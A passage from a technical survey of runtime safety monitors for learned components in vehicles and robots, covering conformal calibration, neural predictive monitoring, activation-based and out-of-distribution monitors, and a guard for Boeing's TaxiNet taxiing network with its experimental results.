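A direct remedy is to treat the runs that end in a violation as a group of their own. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use a neural network to score how dangerous a car's planned trajectory looks. In its simplest form, the calibration sorts the scores of those trajectories that led to a collision and sets the alarm threshold so that about 90 per cent of them lie above it. By the same counting argument as before, a new trajectory that leads to a collision has at least a 90 per cent chance of causing an alarm. It makes no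 difference how rare collisions are, because only they enter the calculation. (The full method also adjusts the threshold to the scene, giving more weight to similar calibration examples.)

Marques and colleagues tested two networks in CARLA on 15,321 video frames, each with a planned trajectory. In 2,489 of them, following the trajectory for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

| Method | Unsafe frames with an alarm | Safe frames with an alarm |
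|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated networks | 4.6% and 39.1% | 0.3% and 1.9% |
| One threshold for safe and unsafe frames | 70.9% and 66.7% | 15.4% and 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 89.6% and 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

Separate calibration brought the detection rate close to the intended 90 per cent, but the monitor then raised an alarm on about half of the safe frames. About one frame in six was unsafe in this test. If only one planned trajectory in a hundred led to a collision, about one alarm in 58 would be justified at the first network's rates. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly be usable, so the monitor could only trigger a milder response, such as slowing down or planning again.

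The method also needs recorded or simulated collisions, at least 9 for a miss rate of 10 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent. These should come from separate drives, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical. Marques and colleagues had 40,455 frames but only 90 drives, and they acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in their experiments. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for aircraft manoeuvres, and the measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

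### Coverage given the verdict

A passenger in a car whose monitor reports "safe" would want to know how often such reports are wrong. Marginal coverage only loosely bounds this error rate, which is the probability of a violation given a "safe" report.

A motion planner usually generates several candidate trajectories and selects the one that looks best. This favours candidates whose safety the network has overestimated, so error bounds calibrated on randomly chosen candidates would be too small. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates on the trajectories that the planner selects. Its monitor predicts how much room the car will have, subtracts the error bound, and certifies the trajectory if the result is not negative.

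The test used 300 driving sessions and an allowed failure probability of 10 per cent. When the monitor used a single forecast of the other vehicles' motion, the error bound was 1.43 metres, and it certified 68.7 per cent of trajectories. When it averaged over the worst of many sampled forecasts, the bound fell to 0.03 metres, because these cautious forecasts already allowed for most of the error, and the share of certified trajectories rose to 87.3 per cent.

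The guarantee still bounds the probability that a trajectory both receives a certificate and fails. Up to 0.10 / 0.873, or about 11.5 per cent, of the certificates could therefore be wrong, compared with 14.6 per cent for the monitor that used single forecasts. This limit is only slightly above 10 per cent because most trajectories receive a certificate. The actual error rate was probably lower, since the measured coverage was between 93.3 and 96.7 per cent.

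Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, directly guarantee the accuracy of accepted outputs. They study machine-learning systems that return an answer only when it seems reliable enough, but the same calculation would work for a monitor's "safe" verdicts. The designers fix the rule for accepting an answer, then count the errors among accepted answers on held-out data. If the true error rate were 5 per cent or more, the probability of finding no errors among n accepted cases would be at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. After 59 accepted cases without an error, the designers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, they need 299 error-free cases.

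Separate guarantees for several groups need even more data. With ten groups and the same overall confidence, splitting the permitted failure probability equally leaves 0.5 per cent for each guarantee, so every group needs 104 accepted cases instead of 59. Priye and colleagues find that the main difficulty is often having enough data to issue a certificate at all. They take this into account when choosing how finely to divide the groups, and show that splitting the failure probability unequally can make more certificates possible.

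### Bounds that survive a limited shift

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A distribution shift, such as a change in the weather or the difference between a simulator and a real road, can invalidate them. The monitor can also cause a shift. If a car brakes after every alarm, its runs no longer resemble calibration runs recorded without a monitor.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the designers know an upper limit ε on the shift. If they measure it by the total variation distance, no event's probability differs by more than ε between calibration and use. A bound that covers 97 per cent of runs under the calibration conditions then still covers at least 95 per cent in use if ε is 2 per cent. The quantile rule becomes

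p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉,

so with 199 trajectories and δ = 5 per cent, the monitor uses the 194th smallest error instead of the 190th. The data requirement grows as ε approaches δ. It is 33 trajectories for a shift of 2 per cent and 99 for 4 per cent. At 5 per cent the bound becomes infinite, because the shift alone could account for every permitted failure.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an F-16 example in which the random variation in altitude was larger in use than during calibration. They aimed for 80 per cent coverage and set ε to 0.142. The direct method reached this target only with the correction, while the indirect methods reached it without the correction because they were already overcautious.

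In a second test, a simulated robot arm moved a small box past a human inspector. At deployment, the box's starting area, a square with 20-centimetre sides, was shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions. Even this small shift leaves the old and new areas overlapping by only about 90 per cent, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is almost 0.1, which would rule out any guarantee at δ = 5 per cent. Total variation distance does not measure how far the box has moved. If the box always started at one exact point, moving that point by a millimetre would produce the largest possible distance, 1.

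The method requires only a limit on the shift in the prediction errors, which cannot exceed the shift in the trajectories. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it at 0.051 for the direct method and used 0.076 for the indirect ones. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same correction to requirements that also describe spatial relations.

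The estimates for the robot arm came from 800 trajectories under the old conditions and 800 under the new ones. A designer with 800 trajectories from the new conditions can calibrate on those and does not need ε. The correction is most useful when such data are missing, but then the designer has to guess ε. Zhao and colleagues made their estimates to validate the method, and suggest treating ε in practice as a tuning parameter, as engineers commonly do in robust control.

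## Neural monitors that see only noisy measurements or images

Most of the conformal monitors above forecast a trajectory and then check it against a requirement. In neural predictive monitoring, a network takes a short history of noisy measurements and directly predicts whether the system will reach an unsafe state within a fixed time. The original 2019 method required the full state. Cairoli and colleagues extended it to partially observable systems in 2021, and Skurka and colleagues later used the conformal monitor from that paper as a baseline.

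### Moving the slow analysis offline

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach from its current state. It is hardest for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with switches between modes. A water tank whose pump turns on and off is one example. No algorithm solves the problem for all hybrid systems, and the tools that handle many of them are generally too slow to run while the system operates. In their 2023 tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues therefore run the analysis in advance on sampled states and train a network on the resulting labels.

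The 2021 study did not need reachability tools, because a single simulation determines each state's label in a deterministic system. Once trained, the network produced a verdict in less than a microsecond, and checking the verdict's reliability took up to two milliseconds more.

### Straight to a verdict, or through the state

Cairoli and colleagues compared two designs. The end-to-end design uses a single convolutional network to classify the measurements directly as "safe" or "unsafe". In the two-step design, one network reconstructs the sequence of hidden states and another classifies the reconstructed sequence. The classifier first trains on true states, so reconstruction errors could cause misclassifications. A final round of training therefore adjusts both networks together.

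They tested the designs on six simulated systems, using 50,000 sequences for training, 8,500 for calibration and 10,000 for testing on each. For five of the systems, the table gives the number of missed alarms (unsafe cases that the network classified as safe) before and after a rejection rule discarded doubtful predictions.

| System | Measured, with noise | End-to-end: missed alarms | End-to-end: rejected | Two-step: missed alarms | Two-step: rejected |
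|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | energy only | 155, then 7 | 27.3% | 91, then 10 | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 2 of 4 variables | 30, then 0 | 5.8% | 17, then 0 | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | all 3 levels | 20, then 2 | 7.5% | 56, then 4 | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 6 of 7 variables | 66, then 0 | 7.4% | 52, then 0 | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | altitude only | 19, then 0 | 8.5% | 8, then 0 | 4.0% |

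Accuracy on these systems ranged from 96.3 to 99.6 per cent for the end-to-end design and from 98.4 to 99.8 per cent for the two-step design, which has the advantage of training on the true states as well as the labels. The two-step design also estimated states well. On the pendulum, its average relative error was 0.02, compared with 0.20 for an unscented Kalman filter, a standard estimation method. The exception was the water tanks, where the two-step design had more missed alarms than the end-to-end design. The measurements for the tanks already include every state variable, so reconstruction can only reduce the noise.

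These test sequences were independent, whereas a monitor in use receives overlapping stretches of a single run. When Cairoli and colleagues trained and tested on overlapping sequences, the end-to-end design was more accurate on four of the six systems. On one of those four, a model of a spiking neuron, its accuracy was 95.0 per cent, against 90.4 per cent for the design that reconstructs the state. The experiments therefore don't establish that reconstructing the state is better in operation.

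### Rejecting doubtful verdicts

The rejection rule uses conformal prediction to compare the network's scores on a new case with its scores on the calibration cases. Suppose the network scores "safe" at 0.8 and "unsafe" at 0.2. If only 3 per cent of calibration cases had a score below 0.8 for their correct label, the verdict "safe" has a credibility of 0.03. This is low because the network usually gives the correct label a much higher score. The confidence in "safe" comes from the same comparison for "unsafe". If 1 per cent of calibration cases had a score below 0.2 for their correct label, the confidence is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

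A linear classifier learns which combinations of credibility and confidence tend to go with errors, based on the network's mistakes on the calibration data. The monitor rejects verdicts with those combinations.

On the helicopter, the two-step monitor rejected about 403 of 10,000 verdicts to catch 16 errors, so 96 per cent of the rejected verdicts were correct. At that rate, a monitor issuing ten verdicts a second would reject one about every 2.5 seconds on average. That is too often to trigger an emergency landing each time, so the system would need a milder fallback or a slower analysis to settle the doubtful cases.

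### Retraining on the rejected cases

Rejected cases also show where the network needs more data. Cairoli and colleagues sampled 50,000 more cases, kept those that the rule rejected, labelled them by simulation and divided them between the training and calibration sets. This is a form of active learning, which uses the current model to choose the next examples to label. After one round, the average rejection rate fell from 11 to 8 per cent for the end-to-end design and from 9 to 6 per cent for the two-step design.

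Cairoli and colleagues describe the overall effect of retraining as a slight improvement, but across the five systems in the table, the end-to-end design made 638 errors both before and after it. Missed alarms rose from 290 to 352, while false alarms fell from 348 to 286. The rejection rule failed to catch 22 of the missed alarms, up from 9. For the two-step design, total errors fell from 388 to 343, and undetected missed alarms from 14 to 11. Counts this small may partly reflect chance. Still, the rejection rule treats both types of error alike, so the procedure does not prioritise reducing missed alarms, the more dangerous type. Cairoli and colleagues point out that a designer could train the rule to detect only missed alarms.

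Retraining also breaks the conformal guarantee, because the added cases make the calibration data differ from the data encountered in use. Coverage still rose in the experiments.

### From measurements to camera images

Images make the task much harder. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares networks that predict safety directly from images with pipelines that forecast the future scene and then classify the forecast. On a simulated racing car, a direct convolutional network misclassified 27 per cent of unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 54 per cent at 180 frames. The most accurate pipeline misclassified 18 and 36 per cent. On a small physical car, both methods missed about 42 per cent of unsafe cases when predicting 90 frames ahead.

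Pipelines have the same weakness as the two-step design, since the second network receives the first one's errors. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the classifier misclassified 0.4 per cent of unsafe scenes as safe on ordinary racing-car images, but 53 per cent on forecast images that looked very different from its training data. Adjusting the classifier to each incoming image reduced the latter rate to 7 per cent. The adjustment needs no labels, because it aims only to make the classifier's answers confident and consistent across several altered copies of the same image.

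### A vision monitor for requirements that change

Each of these networks learns one definition of "unsafe", so a new rule requires new labels and retraining. The monitor of Hoxha and colleagues avoids this by predicting the robustness of a fixed set of basic requirements. In their experiments, these requirements concern seven quantities, including the clearance in several directions, progress towards a goal and a speed margin. For each quantity, the network estimates the lowest and highest values over five time windows, ranging from the last step to the last 16 steps. Hoxha and colleagues call the resulting 7 · 2 · 5 = 70 numbers the semantic basis.

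Suppose an operator introduces the rule "the robot has kept clear of pedestrians for the last 4 steps and has reached the goal at some time in the last 16". The monitor looks up its estimates for the two parts of the rule, say 1.4 and 0.9. If the error bound is 0.5 for each, the true values are at least 0.9 and 0.4. The rule's robustness is the smaller of the two true values, so it is at least 0.4. The monitor can therefore certify the rule without further learning.

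Hoxha and colleagues prove that no representation with less information can support all these rules. Each basic requirement is itself a rule that an operator may ask about, so any sufficient representation must determine all 70 numbers. (The proof assumes that the rules are evaluated by functions that never enlarge the worst error, as "and" and "or" are.)

A rule about a quantity outside the fixed set of seven needs new training. All the rules concern the past and present, so the monitor can certify that the robot has kept its distance but not that it will continue to. *AnySafe* (2025) handles changing requirements by letting the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. Its safety filter then predicts whether the robot can stay away from similar situations.

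The certificate guarantees, with 90 per cent coverage, that the lower bounds for all rules in the family hold together, either at a randomly chosen time or, in its stronger form, throughout an episode. An operator who needs only one rule can calculate a tighter bound from the stored calibration errors, without new data. The results below use these single-rule bounds.

### Estimating the past or remembering it

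Hoxha and colleagues compared the semantic basis with a rolling monitor, which estimates only the seven current values and stores them. The rolling monitor can evaluate rules over any window of up to 16 steps, but errors in all the stored estimates affect the result.

The first test simulated a crossroads where a robot had to avoid three pedestrians, and used overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels. It had 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. The table shows the results for the rule that the front margin stayed positive throughout the window, under the weaker guarantee.

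| Test and window | Semantic: error bound | Semantic: steps certified | Rolling: error bound | Rolling: steps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads, 1 step | 0.33 | 98.9% | 0.21 | 98.6% |
| Crossroads, 16 steps | 0.56 | 87.4% | 2.25 | 60.0% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 98.1% | 0.91 | 98.1% |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 85.5% | 2.94 | 74.4% |

The rolling monitor has to allow for the worst error among 17 stored estimates, so its bound grows with the window, whereas the semantic monitor has to allow only for the error in one number. Under the stronger guarantee, both monitors became very cautious. On the 16-step crossroads rule, they certified only about 36 per cent of steps, although the rule held almost all the time.

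The front-margin rule was almost never broken, so it shows little about missed violations. For another Waymo rule, which held on 96 per cent of steps, the semantic monitor certified 85 per cent of steps, and 98.5 per cent of those certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9 per cent of the steps on which the rule was broken, while the rolling monitor certified 10.4 per cent of them.

### What a history of observations reveals

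A history of measurements can reveal a variable that no sensor measures. In the enzyme system, the danger is that the fourth variable, s₄, reaches 4.5, and s₄ is the only variable without a measurement. But it affects how fast the fifth one changes:

rate of change of s₅ = 0.7 · s₁ − s₄ · s₅.

The monitor receives s₁ and s₅, and two successive readings of s₅ show roughly how fast it is changing, so the equation can be solved for s₄. Noise makes the result less accurate, especially when s₅ is small. The network isn't given this equation, but it can learn the relationship from examples.

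The pendulum shows why one reading may not be enough. Its energy reading depends on the cosine of the angle, which is the same for equal tilts to the left and right. A pendulum that tilts right and moves right is heading towards the danger zone, while one that tilts left by the same amount and moves right at the same speed is returning to upright. Both give the same reading, but their next readings differ because the tilt has grown in one case and shrunk in the other.

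In the crossroads experiment, the network receives only the latest four images, even for rules that cover 16 steps. If a pedestrian came too close ten steps ago and has since walked away, those images may not show the encounter, so the semantic monitor has to infer it from the present scene. The rolling monitor, by contrast, stored an estimate when the pedestrian was near.

When images show the relevant state, they can work almost as well as direct access to it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested this on a system small enough to solve exactly. Of 250 starting states from which the exact controller could guarantee safety, a learned controller kept the system safe from 240 when using images and 246 when using the true state.

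Some quantities affect the observations only when it is too late to prevent a failure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. With the camera alone, the monitor put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With an added touch sensor, this happened once in 50 trials.

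Kim and colleagues then set the alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, aiming to let through 12 per cent of spills. With these thresholds, both monitors let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials. From an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the monitor with the touch sensor allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the camera monitor in only 18 per cent. Calibration made the camera monitor safer, but the monitor could still hardly distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. This error is irreducible with the camera alone, and only another sensor or an informative action, such as weighing the bottle, could reduce it.

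A network can also discard information that its images contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied a planner that steered a ball through a simulated maze containing a block. The planner's network compressed each image into 192 numbers, which did not preserve the block's position. A safety filter using these numbers never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one in 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position. Given the same images, a separate network trained on safety labels distinguished them in 86 per cent of pairs.

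After calibration, both filters accepted about 2 per cent of dangerous actions overall. But when the block caused the danger, the filter that used the planner's numbers accepted 15.3 per cent of dangerous actions, against 2.9 per cent for the other. An overall miss rate can therefore hide a type of accident that a monitor is largely unable to predict. If a monitor's representation is fixed, the choice of basic quantities affects safety, because no later rule can recover information that the representation omits.

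### Errors in the labels and the simulator

A network trained on the output of an analysis tool also learns the tool's mistakes. Many reachability tools overestimate the set of reachable states, so they sometimes cannot rule out a danger that does not exist. In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues label such cases unsafe, which teaches the network to raise false alarms. Other tools search for a trajectory that breaks the rule, but a violation may exist even if the search finds none. Labelling the state safe would then teach the network to miss the violation.

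Conformal calibration does not correct these errors if the calibration labels come from the same source. If a simulator models a tank's pump as stronger than it is, the network will learn that a falling water level recovers, and the calibration runs will show the same recovery. The coverage then measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator.

Calibration with correct labels can keep the miss rate low even if the training labels were wrong. Mootz and colleagues trained their networks on labels that counted collisions during the braking after a push but not during the push itself. On new episodes with corrected labels, the calibrated filters accepted only about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. In general, a network trained on poor labels needs a stricter threshold to reach the same miss rate, so it refuses more safe actions.

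Some simulator errors can be detected while the monitor is running. When Cairoli and colleagues raised the variance of the sensor noise on the water tanks from 0.01, the value used in training, to 0.25, accuracy fell and the monitor rejected more verdicts. They suggest treating a rise in the rejection rate as a warning that conditions have changed. A wrongly modelled pump might not raise the rate, because each reading could still look normal.

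Real recordings can have a similar problem. For the Waymo test, Hoxha and colleagues drew bird's-eye views from the recorded vehicle positions instead of using camera footage. If the recording had missed a vehicle, both the image and the reference values would omit it, and the test would count the monitor's "safe" verdict as correct.

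## Monitoring a neural network that steers an aircraft on the taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

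Neural monitors trained on reachability labels predict whether a system will become unsafe. A monitor for TaxiNet can have the narrower task of checking whether the network's current estimate is good enough to steer by. It cannot compare the estimate with the aircraft's true position, which is unknown during operation.

### When TaxiNet fails

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet on a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. They ran about 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the starting position, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the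 failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

Some causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it steered the aircraft off the runway where an intersection with another runway hid the markings. Its poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain because the images were bright and sharp. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture after noon. Switching off shadows in the simulator eliminated the afternoon fluctuations.

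After retraining on more varied images, the best version left the runway less often, in 0.6 per cent of runs, but it still failed at the intersection. Retraining helps with failures that designers have found and can reproduce, so a monitor has to handle the rest.

### Recorded patterns and ranges of neuron activity

One kind of monitor compares the network's internal activity with its activity on the training images. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor for the many networks whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so that each neuron is either on or off. After training, the designers run the training images through the network again and record the on-off patterns in a layer near the output, with a separate list for each class. They include only images that the network classified correctly. In use,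 the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern isn't in the list for the class that the network has chosen.

Requiring an exact match is strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19 per cent of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

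| Differences allowed | Images with an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Allowing more differences makes each alarm more informative, but the monitor then misses most of the errors.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the range of each neuron's values instead of whether it is on or off. Their illustration has a layer of two neurons and two classes, here A and B. The four training images of class A gave the value pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The range for class A is therefore 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. For class B, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. Each pair of ranges forms a rectangle, or "box". Suppose that the network assigns four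 new images to class A:

| Neuron values | Inside the box for A? | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50) | yes | silence |
| (0.45, 0.30) | no, the second value is too low | alarm |
| (0.02, 0.30) | no, both values are too low | alarm |
| (0.31, 0.51) | yes | silence |

An on-off monitor would accept the second image because both neurons are on, as in every training image of class A. The third image lies inside the box for class B, but the box monitor checks only the box for the class the network predicted. No training image of class A combined such a low first value with such a high second value as the fourth image, but the box monitor cannot detect unusual combinations because it stores each value's range separately. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping similar training images and giving each group its own smaller box.

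The check takes less than a millisecond per image, even with several layers. It never raises an alarm on an image used to build it, but it can raise false alarms on new images. Designers can reduce these false alarms by enlarging the boxes, but the check then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Activation monitors are one kind of out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data. A typical detector scores each image by how unusual it is. Designers set the alarm threshold using ordinary images kept out of training, so that, say, 99 per cent of them score below it.

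The methods differ in how they calculate the score. For a classifier, the simplest score uses the probability the network assigns to its chosen class, and a low probability counts as unusual. Henzinger and colleagues found that this worked poorly, because their networks often assigned probabilities near 1 to images from classes they had never seen. Another score measures how far the current neuron values are from their training averages, relative to how much they normally vary. A third method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, and treats an image as unusual if the network reconstructs it badly.

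According to the overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), machine-learning researchers later used on-off patterns in an unusual-input detector that outperformed other detectors of the time. Such rankings usually come from tests of how well a detector separates one collection of images from another. These tests do not measure how many of the network's errors the detector would catch.

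### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the wrong test for a safety monitor. Networks often handle unusual inputs correctly and fail on ordinary ones, so a monitor that flags unusual inputs raises false alarms and misses some failures.

One of Guérin and colleagues' networks classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4 per cent after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose that it receives 1,000 photographs of each kind and that a perfect detector rejects all the brightened ones and no others. The detector catches 196 errors, but it also discards 804 correct answers and lets through 63 errors on ordinary photographs. It is also unclear whether a moderately brightened photograph should count as unusual. Guérin and colleagues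 point out that somebody has to decide this, and that the network's errors need not match the decision.

They then simulated a perfect detector in 54 test scenarios, using the known origin of each image. Conditions were most favourable for the detector when the unusual images showed classes that the network did not know, because every answer on such an image is wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most cases. It missed more when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

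These tests mixed ordinary images with whole collections of unusual ones, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. If only 1 per cent of the images in use came from unknown classes, and the network misclassified 6.3 per cent of the others, a detector that perfectly identified images from unknown classes would catch only about 14 per cent of the errors.

The choice of test also changes which monitor ranks first. Among six real detectors, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it was not the best at recognising unusual images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging every monitor by the errors it catches, on test data that include unusual images.

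There is a reasonable defence of novelty detection, much of it published before this critique. Henzinger and colleagues regard predicting errors on familiar inputs as a separate, complementary task. Cheng and colleagues add that an alarm for an unseen pattern is always genuine, in the sense that nothing similar occurred in training. They also expect test data to differ from what a car encounters on the road, which makes any measured error rate hard to certify. Designers can test an error detector only on errors they have examples of. An unusual input is a sign that their test results may not apply, even if the network's answer happens to be right.

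The disagreement is partly about what an alarm should mean. The critique is correct if an alarm should mean "this output is probably wrong", since about two thirds of even the strictest alarms in the digit experiment were raised on correctly classified images. But the monitor needs to detect novelty if an alarm should mean "nobody has tested the network on anything like this". TaxiNet could benefit from both kinds of alarm. Its training images may have lacked shadows and intersections, and a novelty detector might then have flagged images containing them. But Fremont and colleagues also found failures at favourable times of day and on unobstructed parts of the runway, where the images may not have looked unusual.

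### Learned conditions on weather and time of day

A monitor can also check whether the aircraft is in circumstances where the network tends to fail, without looking at the network's internal activity. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) built such a monitor for TaxiNet from 500 simulated runs.

They first selected data that the aircraft could observe reliably in use, such as the weather and the time of day. They advise against using the camera images or the network's output, since the monitor is supposed to check these. They then labelled each moment of each run as safe if the aircraft met its requirement in at least eight of the ten time steps starting five steps later. The delay gives the system time to respond to an alarm. From the labelled data, an algorithm learned a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that leads to either an alarm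 or no alarm. They set the algorithm's penalties so that the tree would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

The labels depend on where the aircraft went, so the tree learns to predict failures of the whole system. A network error that the controller soon corrects does not count as a failure. This addresses the general problem that good benchmark results for one component do not establish that the complete system is safe (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*).

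The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised its alarm mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the shadow was visible. The tree had no information about shadows, but the time and weather were a good substitute for it.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, but the tree had no input for them. Torfah and colleagues added this input and let the monitor use the last ten time steps. The new tree raised its alarm after ten steps on skid marks and handed control to a simple substitute for a human pilot, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again after the marks ended.

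Designers still have to think of the right conditions. Fremont and colleagues included a tyre mark in their earlier simulations but removed it because it barely affected their version of TaxiNet. Torfah and colleagues suggest that a single mark could mislead designers because the aircraft recovers from a small patch, while a long stretch produces a series of errors.

These monitors are easy to inspect because an engineer can read the questions in a small tree, but they are coarse. A tree that flags every clear afternoon as unsafe takes control from the network during many stretches that the network would have handled well. Torfah and colleagues show the improvement with example runs but do not report how often the trees missed dangers or raised false alarms.

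A monitor can also perform worse in some conditions. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) examines a monitor that forecasts safety violations during taxiing. Its accuracy depended mainly on time of day, cloud cover and the aircraft's starting heading. The paper recommends extra vigilance in the conditions where the monitor performs worst.

### A guard that learns from the network's errors

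Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a guard for TaxiNet from its neuron activity and known errors. Standard checks did not suit the network because it outputs numbers instead of classes and its neurons do not simply switch off at zero. The team took 5,554 images with known positions and marked TaxiNet's estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. A decision-tree algorithm searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with wrong estimates. One resulting rule had eight conditions and applied to 755 images, all with wrong estimates. The guard rejects an image if any of the selected rules applies.

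The guard rejected 1,983 of another 11,108 images, or 17.9 per cent. To evaluate it, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided headings into left, straight and right. The network chose the wrong group for 3,333 images. Their tables imply that the guard rejected 1,143 of these (34 per cent), along with 840 of the 7,775 images with the correct heading group (11 per cent). The position estimate may have been wrong in some of those 840 images.

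These rates do not show whether the guard makes the aircraft safer, because some errors cancel out within a few steps while others push the aircraft towards the edge of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore analysed the closed loop, in which the network's estimate affects the steering and the steering determines the next image.

### From an error table to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the neural network with tables of error probabilities, because modelling both in detail under all possible lighting would be impractical. Of 7,035 test images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". The model therefore gives these outputs probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead. A second table gives the probabilities for the aircraft's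 position, which is divided into five bands from far left to far right.

At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading from the tables. The controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right, and a fixed rule gives the aircraft's next position and heading. The result is a Markov chain. The aircraft has left the taxiway when it is more than 8 metres from the centreline.

The aircraft is most likely to leave the taxiway within three moves through the following sequence. It starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. A false report makes the controller turn right, with probability 0.27. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading further right, so it should turn left, but with probability 0.20 another error makes it go straight. It is then far to the right, and with probability 0.17 it goes straight again and leaves the taxiway. The whole sequence has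 probability 0.27 · 0.20 · 0.17, or about 0.009.

For the model with the guard, Păsăreanu and colleagues recalculated the tables using only the accepted images. The three probabilities fall to 0.24, 0.15 and 0.11, and their product to 0.004. None of the three improvements is large, but together they more than halve the risk. For longer runs, the published transition probabilities give approximately these results:

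| Moves | Probability of leaving the taxiway, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 7% | 4% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% |

The relative benefit shrinks from more than half to about a third as the runs get longer. The comparison between the two columns is more informative than the absolute figures, because both columns use the same controller and the same rule for the aircraft's movement. The absolute figures are not realistic estimates for an aircraft, since a single steering action in the model can move the aircraft by a whole band. Păsăreanu and colleagues left a check against hardware simulations for future work.

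The test data are also a limited sample, so the probabilities in the tables are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the results, but their program could not finish within two hours for runs of more than three moves.

When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts the run. With a rejection rate of 17.9 per cent, each step needs about 1.2 images on average. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. Over 30 steps, this gives roughly one aborted run in a million, the same order of magnitude that Păsăreanu and colleagues report.

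### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Like the belief update in the landing problem, the chain treats errors in successive images as independent given the aircraft's true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that their test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. On a real taxiway, the light, shadows and markings hardly change from one image to the next, so errors tend to persist.

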